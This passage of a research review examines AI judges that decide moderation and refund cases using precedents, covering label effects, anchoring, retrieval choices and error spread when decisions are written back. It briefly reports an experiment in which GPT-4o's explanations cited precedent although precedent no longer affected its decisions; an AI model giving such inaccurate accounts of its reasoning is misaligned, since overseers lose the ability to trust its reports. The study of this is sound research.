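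Rewriting a rule can also reduce disagreement among interpreters. In this experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played 12 interpreters by following each instruction in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings for five contentious rules, and the researchers selected wordings that reduced entropy. On 5,000 new conversations, the rules' average entropies, which had ranged from 0.265 to 0.413, fell to between 0.016 and 0.096. An average of 0.413 would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, and an average of 0.016 if one dissented in about one conversation in 26.

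The new wording of the torture rule requires a response to "not promote or condone" torture. The answer about spreadsheets now clearly complies, but so does an answer that describes torture with complete indifference, which the original rule arguably forbids. Seven people compared the new wordings with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected versions, but the new torture rule still requires less than the old one. The researchers acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what its makers intended. Also, one model played all 12 interpreters, so we don't know whether different models would agree on the new wording.

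Platform policies are more specific than constitutional principles. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged):

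F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some models received only short definitions of the prohibited categories, while others also received the platform's reasons, detailed enforcement rules, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

With the full policy, the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. The two researchers agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance (a Cohen's κ of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). So more detailed rules prevented many mistakes but left some close calls on which careful human readers also differ, and precedents might settle these.

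### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang compared their voting procedure, which they call case law grounding, with written rules. They first described it in 2023 and published a larger set of experiments in 2025.

The 2025 experiments used two tasks. In one, the judge decided whether to keep or remove comments from the Reddit communities r/Coronavirus, r/Games, and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict). In the other, the judge rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as one of two groups would rate them. One group had seen toxic posts but had never been a target of them, and the other had been a target.

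Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users who frequented these communities and 60 people from the survey platform Prolific who belonged to one of the two rater groups. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks under both conditions. The correct answer for a Reddit comment was the moderators' decision, and for a toxicity rating it was the group's average, rounded to a whole number.

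The table gives the change in accuracy compared with written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | Binding precedents, people | Binding precedents, GPT-4 Turbo | Non-binding examples, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 | No significant difference |
| Raters who had been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 | No significant difference |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 | No significant difference |
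| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 | No significant difference |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) | +20.0 |

These gains are large, but they come from small human samples. Each participant judged ten items. The r/Coronavirus test used only one batch of ten comments, and Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch in each condition. A gain of 23.3 points there means each person got two or three more comments right.

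The first and last columns come from the same participants, who each marked which of the 15 retrieved cases applied and then also decided freely. The two columns therefore differ only in whether the vote or the person determines the final decision. In four groups, only the vote did significantly better than written rules.

The 2023 experiment, with 156 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, had a similar result. On comment moderation, accuracy was 50.8% with written rules, 61.7% with binding precedents, and 47.9% when people saw the precedents but decided freely. Binding precedents also raised the median agreement between people (Fleiss' κ, another measure on which 0 is chance) from −0.105 with written rules to 0.328. Chen and Zhang attribute this to a binding vote leaving less room for each person's own views.

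The case for binding precedents is weaker than it first looks, though. In 2025, Chen and Zhang compared binding and non-binding precedents with written rules, but did not report a direct test of one against the other. With so few participants, the results can't rule out a moderate benefit from non-binding precedents. In r/AmItheAsshole the order reversed, and free decisions were about 17 points more accurate than the binding vote. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would make precedents less useful. That might explain why the vote added little, but not why the same cases helped people who decided freely.

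The experiments also made this comparison only with people. The 15 cases did not fit into GPT-4 Turbo's context window together, so the model judged the relevance of one case at a time and never made a free decision. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model should follow a vote or use its own judgment.

### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang also calculated, without repeating the experiment, what would have happened with fewer retrieved cases. They took the precedents that each judge had chosen from the 15 and discarded any not among the nearest one, three, five or ten.

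Adding cases did not reliably improve decisions, and the differences between neighboring case counts were not statistically significant. In most groups, accuracy eventually stopped improving, at around three cases for the raters who had not been a target and around five for r/Coronavirus. Accuracy for r/Games was still improving at ten.

Retrieving very few cases was risky. If the system retrieves only one case and its outcome is wrong for the new comment, the judge can't choose the right answer. With more cases, at least one is more likely to have the right outcome. A platform can't easily find the best number for itself, because it would need a set of new cases whose correct answers it already knows. Chen and Zhang advise against using very small numbers of cases.

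### When the precedents and the answers share a source

In the Reddit experiments, the precedents and the correct answers were both past decisions by the same moderators. Suppose the moderators of r/Games regularly removed mild criticism of a popular studio, although no guideline forbids it. A judge with precedents would learn to remove such comments and be marked correct, while a judge with only the guidelines would keep them and be marked wrong. The score therefore measures agreement with past decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. Yao and colleagues found that four of seven models follow the recorded outcomes of closely similar cases, so a mistake in the record can easily spread to new decisions.

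The objection is weaker for the toxicity task, because the judge is supposed to predict how a group of people would rate a post, and the group can't be wrong about its own ratings. But the written rules had another disadvantage, because Chen and Zhang used one list for both groups, although they had chosen groups that rate posts differently. The list also gave signs of toxicity but didn't define the boundary between a 2 and a 3. Precedents contain actual ratings from the right group, so they supply information that the rules lacked.

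The 2023 experiment provides some evidence that judges were doing more than copying the nearest decisions. Chen and Zhang deliberately chose 48 difficult cases for each task, on which a simple vote of the nearest neighbors was right no more than half the time. When a language model first selected the applicable precedents, the vote was right for 93.8% of the comments, compared with 70.8% when the model used written rules. Selecting precedents made the judge better at predicting the moderators' decisions, but the experiment does not show whether the moderators had followed their own rules.

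*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tests a variation in which the judge receives five precedents along with the full written rules. The judges were Jev and Laya, two models that read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. They had to identify which rule a post broke, if any. With precedents, Jev's accuracy rose by 12.35 points in six large Reddit communities and by 22.20 points on Facebook's hate-speech policies. On a wider range of Reddit communities, it rose by only 5.20 points, to 53.6%, where always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. Laya improved on the hate-speech policies but hardly changed on Reddit, where its accuracy fell by 1.4 points in one test and rose by 1.4 in the other.

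A further test on the hate-speech data suggests that Jev may have been matching new sentences to old labels without interpreting the rules. When the prompt included five similar sentences, each with the name of the policy it had violated, Jev chose the right answer for 50.9% of new sentences. Adding the written text of those policies barely changed accuracy (50.8%). Replacing the policy names with arbitrary codes, which gave no indication of what the rules were about, raised it slightly, to 52.5%. This is one model on one dataset, but the result is a reason not to treat higher accuracy as evidence of better interpretation.

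### A test with separate answers

In the Bluesky experiment, the precedents and the test labels came from different sources. Majumdar and colleagues took the precedents from the decisions of Bluesky's own moderation service, but they labeled all 4,000 test posts themselves. Two of them judged each post independently, and a third resolved disagreements.

With separate answers, precedents had no clear advantage over rules. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 with precedents and 0.60 with the full written policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 with precedents and 0.41 with the policy, and Gemma 4 scored 0.47 and 0.52. Only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, too few for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful. Precedents were also more expensive, since each request included many example images. They roughly tripled the cost of labeling the posts with Gemini 3.5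 and GPT-5.6.

This doesn't prove that rules are as good as past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues, who are not professional moderators, labeled the posts using Bluesky's policy categories. That may favor a judge given the policy, much as a moderation log favors a judge given the log.

Majumdar and colleagues got their best results when they used typical examples as precedents, meaning the posts closest to the average for each category. Results were much worse with the posts most similar to the new one, which are what a precedent repository would normally retrieve. These similar examples led models to flag too many posts, probably because the model saw ten violations for every category but only ten safe posts in total. It therefore had dozens of similar violations to compare with a harmless post, but very few safe posts. A repository that contained only removals would have the same problem.

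Encouragingly for precedents, Gemini 3.5 did far better than Bluesky's service, whose decisions it used as precedents. The service had an F1 of only 0.22 on the random posts because it caught just 12% of the violations. One reason for the model's better result may be that Majumdar and colleagues took their safe examples from verified organizations, not from posts that the service had left alone. Among the unflagged posts most similar to flagged ones, 34.6% broke the rules. If those posts had entered the repository as "safe", the model could have learned to miss the same violations.

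### Precedents with reasons written by a model

In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) used precedents to decide whether images were acceptable. Their test set, UnsafeBench, covers 11 policies on subjects ranging from violence to spam, and the model has to work out which policy an image might violate. As a baseline, the model read the definitions of all 11 policies. They compared this with giving the model the policy and the reasoning from the most similar past cases. They used only 16 labeled images per policy to build the repository.

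With precedents, F1 rose from 0.584 to 0.726 for GPT-4o, from 0.569 to 0.691 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.552 to 0.613 for the open-weight model LLaVA. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current ones, which may show gains of a different size.

Much of GPT-4o's gain seems to come from finding the right policy. When Yang and colleagues tested one policy at a time, precedents raised its F1 from 0.712 to 0.771, less than half the gain with 11 policies. The gains were also largest for subjects that people don't usually think of as unsafe. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.273 to 0.743 on public and personal health, but only from 0.475 to 0.510 on hate, and it fell slightly on sexual content. A model can already recognize sexual content fairly well, but it is less likely to identify why a platform would prohibit a picture about health, and a precedent can direct it to the relevant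 rule.

The images in UnsafeBench have human labels but no reasons for those labels, so Yang and colleagues had a model write the reasons for each image, using the labels as a check.

1. The model describes the image, decides whether it violates the policy, and explains why.
2. If the decision matches the human label, the image, description, decision and explanation become a precedent.
3. If it doesn't match, the model criticizes its own description, looking for details that it missed or misread, and writes a new one.
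4. The model decides again, and the case becomes a precedent if the new decision matches the human label.

The model explains its own decision without first seeing the human label. Yang and colleagues found that a model invents more of its reasons when it has to justify an answer it was given.

This check keeps wrong outcomes out of the repository, as long as the human labels are right, but it doesn't test the reasons. If a model reaches the right decision for a bad reason, the precedent will contain that reason and later judges will read it. The check also excludes any image that the model gets wrong twice. Those are the images on which the model's judgment differs most from people's, so they might have been the most valuable precedents.

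Leaving out precedents that were not similar enough also helped. In a comparison of retrieval settings, always supplying the closest precedent raised F1 by 0.112 over the baseline, while supplying only precedents above a similarity threshold raised it by 0.170. The closest case can therefore be a poor guide, which is another reason to doubt Chen and Zhang's rule of following the nearest case when no precedent applies.

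Yang and colleagues also tested how well precedents help with a new policy. They trained LLaVA on ten policies and gave it 16 labeled images for the eleventh, repeating the test with each of the 11 policies as the new one. Its average F1 on the new policy was 0.659, compared with 0.492 for LlavaGuard, a model that relies on training with fixed policies. LLaVA with precedents found 64.7% of the violations of the new policy, compared with 35.9% for LlavaGuard.

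### Training a model to follow the text

Labeling 16 images is not much work, but someone has to do it for every new policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to make such labels unnecessary by training a small language model to apply any policy it is given. The two lead researchers work at Zentropi, the company that offers the model.

They trained the model on policies that contradict one another. They started with a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and harassment, and wrote four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also wrote versions that differed by a single definition, such as one that removed a group from the list of protected groups. They then labeled the same posts under every version. Since a post can violate one version and comply with another, the model has to read the policy and can't succeed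 just by learning which posts look bad.

This works only if the policies are clear, because otherwise the model could do well by guessing what most people find offensive. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model restate each policy in different words. An automated tool labeled the same posts under both wordings. People then examined the posts whose labels differed and revised the policy, repeating the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. The rule-rewriting experiment also used disagreement between readings to find unclear rules, but here people reviewed the disagreements and revised the text.

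The resulting model has 9 billion parameters, which its developers estimate is about 1% of the size of the leading models of the time. Its F1 score was 0.91 on hate speech and 0.90 on toxic speech, compared with 0.87 and 0.75 for GPT-4o. The two models tied at 0.88 on self-harm and at 0.84 on Ethos, a public hate-speech benchmark. GPT-4o is an old baseline here too.

The approach has advantages over a precedent repository. An operator can change a decision by editing the policy, whereas retrieval systems such as CaseLaw and Class-RAG depend on stored cases. CoPE keeps no past decisions that could become outdated or override the policy's text. One disadvantage is that it outputs only a 0 or a 1, without reasons, so a user whose post it removes has nothing specific to dispute.

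Independent evidence on this kind of model is less favorable. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, another model trained to apply different policies, but not CoPE. Of the random Bluesky posts, 2.7% broke the rules, but Shieldstral flagged 34.2%. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose model it was based on.

CoPE's tests also leave out most of the cases for which people want precedents. Its developers evaluated it mainly on policies they had revised until different wordings gave nearly the same labels. The harassment rule from the earlier example would not qualify, because it doesn't settle whether "let him know what they think" encourages abuse. Harassment was also CoPE's weakest subject, with an F1 of 0.73. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. Even their clear policies all supplement general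 rules with examples of borderline cases and how to decide them.

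## Experiments on how models respond to the precedents they are shown

Accuracy scores don't show which part of a past case changed a decision. Each precedent gives the judge at least the facts of an old case and its recorded outcome. If models copy recorded outcomes, whoever maintains the repository has to find and correct the wrong ones. If the facts alone can change a decision, even a repository with no wrong outcomes may cause mistakes. Yao and colleagues measured the two influences separately in seven models. Four of the models shifted their decisions toward the recorded outcomes. The facts shifted decisions in all seven, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect.

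### Changing outcomes and facts separately

The 65 close calls in this experiment are refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased policies from organizations such as Airbnb, eBay, Apple and the US tax authority. For each request, Yao and colleagues wrote six near-copies that change one to five details. The policy calls for approval in three of them (the approve-side cases) and denial in the other three (the deny-side cases). The three annotators who judged the requests also checked 70 of the near-copies, and their consensus matched the intended outcome in all 70.

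The model decides a request after reading either the three approve-side cases or the three deny-side cases. Their recorded outcomes are all APPROVE, all DENY, or missing. Let a(s, o) be the percentage of decisions that approve the request when the past cases come from side s and carry outcome o. The label effect, L, is the average change when the outcomes switch from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same:

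L = ½ [a(approve-side, APPROVE) − a(approve-side, DENY) + a(deny-side, APPROVE) − a(deny-side, DENY)]

The facts contrast, F, is the change when approve-side cases replace deny-side cases and neither set carries an outcome:

F = a(approve-side, none) − a(deny-side, none)

A model that ignored past cases would score zero on both measures. If a model treated a request more favorably because it resembled deserving ones, F would be positive.

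The Airbnb guest's hot water ran out after ten minutes, and the guest reported it on the first day with a video. The host answered that the tank was small and refilled in an hour. In the deny-side cases, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests used up the hot water by leaving a tap on for an hour, or the guest complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. In the approve-side cases, the host canceled the day before arrival, the apartment had no hot water for a whole winter stay, or it had no running water. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times in each condition.

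| Past cases shown with the request | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Deny-side, marked DENY | 0 |
| Deny-side, marked APPROVE | 6 |
| Deny-side, no outcome | 6 |
| Approve-side, no outcome | 0 |

Changing one word in each of the three records reversed every decision. In the last two rows, DeepSeek always approved the refund next to trivial complaints with no recorded outcome, and always refused it next to serious complaints. In one explanation for approving, it described the hot water as a listed amenity that did not function. When refusing, it called the same problem "a minor inconvenience". The policy contains both ideas, and the past cases determined which one the model applied.

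### How far models follow recorded outcomes

DeepSeek showed the same pattern on average. Without past cases it approved 51.5% of the time. The table gives its approval rate with them.

| Past cases shown | Marked APPROVE | No outcome | Marked DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-side | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Deny-side | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Switching the outcomes shown with the past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points when the cases were approve-side and by 44.6 points when they were deny-side, for an average label effect of 39.1 points. The effect was positive under each of the nine policies. Even on the 41 of 65 requests where DeepSeek leaned clearly one way in repeated decisions without past cases, the label effect was 41.5 points.

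Yao and colleagues tested two prompt instructions on DeepSeek, and both reduced the label effect without eliminating it. Telling the model that past decisions may have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1. Letting the model reason before it answered also left much of the effect in place. In a separate test with invented policies, the effect was 55.1 points without reasoning and 37.5 with it.

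The other six models were a small, a middle and a large model from each of the Claude and GPT families. Yao and colleagues also wrote a second set of near-copies for every request, the same-rule set, in which only the details relevant to the disputed criterion change. In the original set, an approve-side case might depend on a different part of the policy, as the canceled booking does. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with "n.d." (not detected) where the 95% interval included zero.

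| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, same-rule set | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, same-rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 (n.d.) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (n.d.) | −3.6 (n.d.) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
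| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (n.d.) | +2.3 (n.d.) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (n.d.) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded outcomes, and in one test Sol moved away from them. Opus may still have responded to the outcomes even though their average effect was near zero, because in the same-rule set APPROVE labels raised its approvals on 11 requests and lowered them on 20. An operator who replaced Haiku with Opus would therefore change how the whole repository works without editing any cases.

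The label effect looks less alarming under the reason model of precedent. If a company refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, it should also refund one who runs out of hot water, since that is the stronger claim. If it refused a guest with no running water, it should also refuse the one who runs out of hot water. DeepSeek's approval rate was highest when the past cases were weak claims marked APPROVE and lowest when they were strong claims marked DENY, much as a judge bound by precedent would behave. But DeepSeek had instructions to apply the written criteria, and under those criteria such precedents were plainly mistakes.

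Precedents also influenced DeepSeek less when they were less relevant. When Yao and colleagues replaced near-copies of the request being judged with near-copies of another request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. Wrong outcomes are therefore most dangerous in precedents that closely match the request, which are the ones a good search is most likely to return.

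### Why favorable facts lead to fewer approvals

With both sets of near-copies, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often after seeing unlabeled approve-side cases than after seeing unlabeled deny-side cases, by 13 to 41 points. For Opus and Sol, the facts of the cases mattered much more than the labels. Removing recorded outcomes from a repository to prevent copying would therefore not make its cases neutral, and might leave the larger influence in place.

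Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model infers from the approve-side cases what the new request lacks. Those cases involved apartments with no hot water and no running water, while this guest had ten minutes of hot water, so the model would treat that difference as decisive whether or not the policy does. The second, contrast bias, is that strong cases raise the model's standard for approval. Yao and colleagues cite a similar result in search evaluation, where language models gave a document a lower score after judging highly relevant ones.

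The data can't show whether the model is drawing sound inferences from the past cases or showing contrast bias. Sound inferences might produce different effects on requests that people would approve and requests they would deny, but for DeepSeek the effects were nearly equal, at −24.6 and −25.0 points respectively. The effect also persisted, at −16.7 points, when the past cases came from a different request. That fits contrast bias slightly better, because those cases reveal less about what the current request is missing, but they still concern the same policy, so the model could be inferring something relevant from them.

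The remedy would depend on which explanation is correct. If the model misreads why the earlier cases succeeded, recording the decisive criterion in each case could help. If seeing strong cases raises the model's standard, the repository might need to include both successful and unsuccessful cases. Yao and colleagues tested neither remedy.

### When correct precedents reduce agreement with people

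In the experiments above, the researchers chose which cases the model saw. Yao and colleagues also built a repository of all 780 near-copies and used a keyword search to retrieve the three best matches under the same policy. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. They then reversed every recorded outcome to see how far wrong labels would spread.

DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points toward the reversed outcomes, and still moved 15.6 points when the repository excluded near-copies of the request. This shift can happen without an attacker, because an accidental labeling mistake affects a model the same way as a deliberate one. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift in Opus or Sol, which might suggest that the largest models can use a repository safely.

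However, in the same test, both models agreed with the human answers less often when all the retrieved cases had correct outcomes than when they saw no past cases, a result that matters more for anyone designing such a system. Agreement fell by 19.7 percentage points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. Each model decided 39 requests three times, so Opus lost a net 23 matching decisions out of 117 and Sol lost 18. Reversing the outcomes did not lower either model's agreement further, and it raised Opus's by 12.0 points, though still not to its level without precedents.

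Even if every label is correct and the designer chooses the strongest model available, adding a repository could therefore make decisions match people's judgment less often. The facts of the past cases are the likely cause, because Sol matched the human answer in 94.9% of decisions without past cases and less often in every condition with unlabeled ones.

This should worry designers, but it doesn't show that precedents make strong models worse in general. The human answers are judgments on close calls by annotators who read only the policy, and nobody tested whether reading the precedents would have changed their minds. Sol also had very little room to improve, because Yao and colleagues chose the requests for being difficult for DeepSeek, and Sol already agreed with people 95% of the time.

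The repository was also unlike most real ones because it contained 12 near-copies of each new request. Yao and colleagues did not test Opus or Sol on the version without them. More importantly, the near-copies were all meant to be clear cases. A close call lies somewhere between the complaint about the shower head and the apartment with no water, so correct decisions on those two don't settle it. People want a repository mainly for earlier close calls that someone with authority has settled, and none of these experiments included one.

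Yao and colleagues present their method as an audit that operators can run on their own systems. It requires a set of close calls, near-copies on both sides, and decisions with the outcomes changed or removed. The fall in agreement for Opus and Sol suggests that operators should also run a simpler test, in which the judge decides cases with known answers with and without the repository. Operators would have to repeat both tests whenever they changed the model, because the effects differed so much within each model family.

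### Choosing and distinguishing precedents

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) uses material from Korean courts to test whether models recognize which precedents apply to a case. Thirteen models received the facts of a dispute and a proposed selection of relevant precedents, and had to say whether the selection was right. This was the hardest of four judicial tasks, with an average F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.699 for judging summaries of court decisions.

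The models were worst at noticing that a relevant precedent was missing. They averaged 33.2% accuracy on those items, although always giving the more common answer would have scored 76.0%. This is a serious weakness for an AI judge, because nothing in the record would show that a precedent was missing, whereas someone could see a wrong precedent there and object to it.

The benchmark probably makes current models look worse than they are. Most of the 13 models tested are small, and they had to answer yes or no without room to reason. Two of the weakest answered yes almost every time, which lowers the averages. The best, GPT-5.4, got 78.2% of the precedent items right. However, the test may be too easy in one respect. It is meant to measure whether models can tell leading cases from superficially similar ones, but its wrong options come from unrelated cases. A repository search returns cases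 that resemble the new one, so the judge faces a harder choice.

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested that harder skill in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. Much as the reason model does, they define a distinction as either a factor that helped the winning side in the precedent but is missing from the new case, such as the landlord's phone number, or a factor for the losing side that appears only in the new case.

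Some distinctions between cases don't justify different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if someone can emphasize it and nobody can downplay it. Suppose the phone number mattered in the landlord case because it let readers contact him. A lawyer could downplay the lack of a number in the restaurant post if the post linked to the owner's personal account, since readers could contact the owner there. If the post gave readers no other way to contact the owner, a lawyer could emphasize the missing number.

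In one experiment, six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared generated pairs of cases, with 253 pairs for each task and four factors per case. The models also received a diagram of how the factors relate to broader concerns. Software worked out the correct answers from the definitions. The models were good at listing distinctions. They were 65% to 92% accurate at judging whether someone could emphasize or downplay a particular distinction, but only 11% to 34% accurate at finding all the significant distinctions in a pair.

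The scoring was strict, giving no credit to a model that missed even one significant distinction, and newer models may do better. But the gap between the tasks is large, and a model that is better at finding differences than at judging their importance can nearly always produce a reason not to follow a precedent. The models also reasoned at greater length on the questions they got wrong, so longer reasoning did not indicate a better answer.

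### Earlier judgments as anchors

Recorded outcomes can influence a judge even when nobody presents them as precedents. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in eight models that scored texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which was random but always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, by up to 0.7 points.

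A second test used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the old labels, but only 11.3% when it saw them. Kapetanovic and colleagues then attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

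Here the earlier judgment concerned the same item, as it would if a user appealed and the AI judge could see its first decision. Such an appeal would be less independent than it looked. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but a similar warning did not reduce the shift when the model scored a text. Like the instructions that Yao and colleagues tried, a warning may help but isn't dependable. Leaving the earlier judgment out of the prompt is more reliable.

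Earlier verdicts can somewhat influence a model's judgments even when they concern unrelated items. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly split. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested, although the average shift was only about five percentage points. The effect was about twice as large on items the model had answered inconsistently without any history, and it was as large after 5 earlier judgments as after 50.

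The direction of this effect is harder to establish. Temkit concludes that a history of judgments tends to push models toward "no", even when the earlier answers were balanced. But in a closer test of two models on computer code, the probability of "yes" rose after both mostly negative and mostly positive histories. Either way, a platform that runs many cases through one conversation to save money lets each decision affect the next, with the largest effect on close cases. Starting a new conversation for each case avoids this problem, so past decisions reach the judge only through the repository.

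### Model judges compared with human judges

Human judges don't follow precedent perfectly either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a real precedent that required such proof, which favored the defendant, and others received one that did not. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which should have made no legal difference.

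Switching to the precedent that favored the defendant made GPT-4o 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction. The judges became 15 points more likely to uphold it, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance. The judges were 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was contemptuous, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference between defendants. Law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment behaved much like GPT-4o.

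By contrast, Opus and Sol did not follow recorded outcomes in the refund experiments, perhaps because precedents had a very different role there. The war-crimes precedents were full court decisions on exactly the disputed question, although GPT-4o had to read them in summary. The refund records gave a one-word outcome without reasons, and the instructions gave priority to the written criteria. A model could reasonably follow the first kind of precedent and not the second. Even in the war-crimes case, the precedent was only persuasive, and GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported overturning them.

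The same experiment suggests that an AI judge's explanations can mislead readers about whether precedent affected its decisions. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still had no measurable effect on its decisions, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. GPT-4o nevertheless mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations.

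The experiment used a single unusual case, and GPT-4o's 100 decisions were repeated runs of one model. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore used a more ordinary dispute over a car accident, which 61 federal judges had already decided for another study. The judge had to choose between the law of the state where the accident happened and the law of the state where both people lived. Wyoming has a fixed rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, and courts there had chosen the law of the shared home state in two precedents.

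GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the human judges gave it 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the shared home state every time, which was always right in the South Dakota cases and always wrong in the Wyoming cases. If the experiment had included only the South Dakota cases, GPT-4.1 would have appeared to follow precedent perfectly. To establish that a judge is following a precedent, an experimenter has to change the precedent and see whether the decision changes too.

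Posner and Saran doubt that all the human departures were mistakes. South Dakota's standard lists several considerations, and one side argued that the two precedents differed because their injuries had involved several states. A judge who accepted that argument was distinguishing the precedents, which the law allows. Some judges may also have used the freedom the standard gave them to avoid a result they thought unjust. The court had assessed the injured woman's losses at $750,000, but Kansas law capped damages at $250,000. Judges applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, when strict application would have required it in 46%.

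Whether an AI judge should do the same depends on who is supposed to adjust the rules. A platform that wants its written policy applied as it stands would prefer GPT-5's consistency. Courts, however, correct the law partly by occasionally refusing to follow a precedent, and a judge that never refuses leaves those corrections to someone else. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

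## What happens when an AI judge's own decisions become precedents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the precedents and the AI judge only read them. With write-back, the judge's own decisions also become precedents, so if it wrongly removes the restaurant post, that decision can influence how it treats the next complaint about a named owner. The mistake may keep spreading, or correct decisions may eventually outnumber it. The outcome depends mostly on how often the judge follows the precedents it retrieves and on who checks a decision before it enters the repository.

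Two small illustrative models make this more exact, though neither describes an actual system. In both, a store holds n cases of one kind, such as posts that invite readers to contact a named business owner, and the same outcome is right for all of them. A share p of the recorded outcomes is wrong. The judge decides one new case at a time, every decision enters the store, and nobody corrects or deletes anything. When the judge decides without using precedents, it is wrong with a fixed probability e.

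### A judge that copies one precedent

In the first model, the judge copies the outcome of one randomly chosen precedent with probability w and otherwise decides afresh. The new decision is therefore wrong with probability

w p + (1 − w) e

Adding it to the n existing cases changes the expected share of wrong cases by

[w p + (1 − w) e − p] / (n + 1) = −(1 − w)(p − e) / (n + 1)

Each decision shrinks the expected gap between p and e by the fraction (1 − w)/(n + 1), which gets smaller as the store grows. If we multiply these reductions together while the store grows from n₀ cases to n, the remaining gap is approximately the original gap times

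(n / n₀)^−(1 − w)

The gap halves when the store grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − w)). This factor is 4 if the judge copies half the time (w = 0.5), but 1,024 if it copies nine times out of ten (w = 0.9). Suppose 30 of the first 100 cases are wrong and the judge errs in 10% of its fresh decisions. With w = 0.5, we expect the share of wrong cases to fall from 30% to 20% by the time the store holds 400 cases. With w = 0.9, the same improvement takes 102,400 cases. With w = 1, the judge never decides afresh, so the expected share stays at 30%.

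As the judge's own decisions are added to the repository, its error rate moves toward e, the judge's error rate on fresh decisions, whether it started above or below e. Early mistakes therefore make up a smaller share of the repository over time, but so do accurate early labels. If experts label the first cases with 2% errors and the judge errs 10% of the time, the repository's error rate slowly rises toward 10%. The repository can be more accurate than the judge's fresh decisions only if it started that way.

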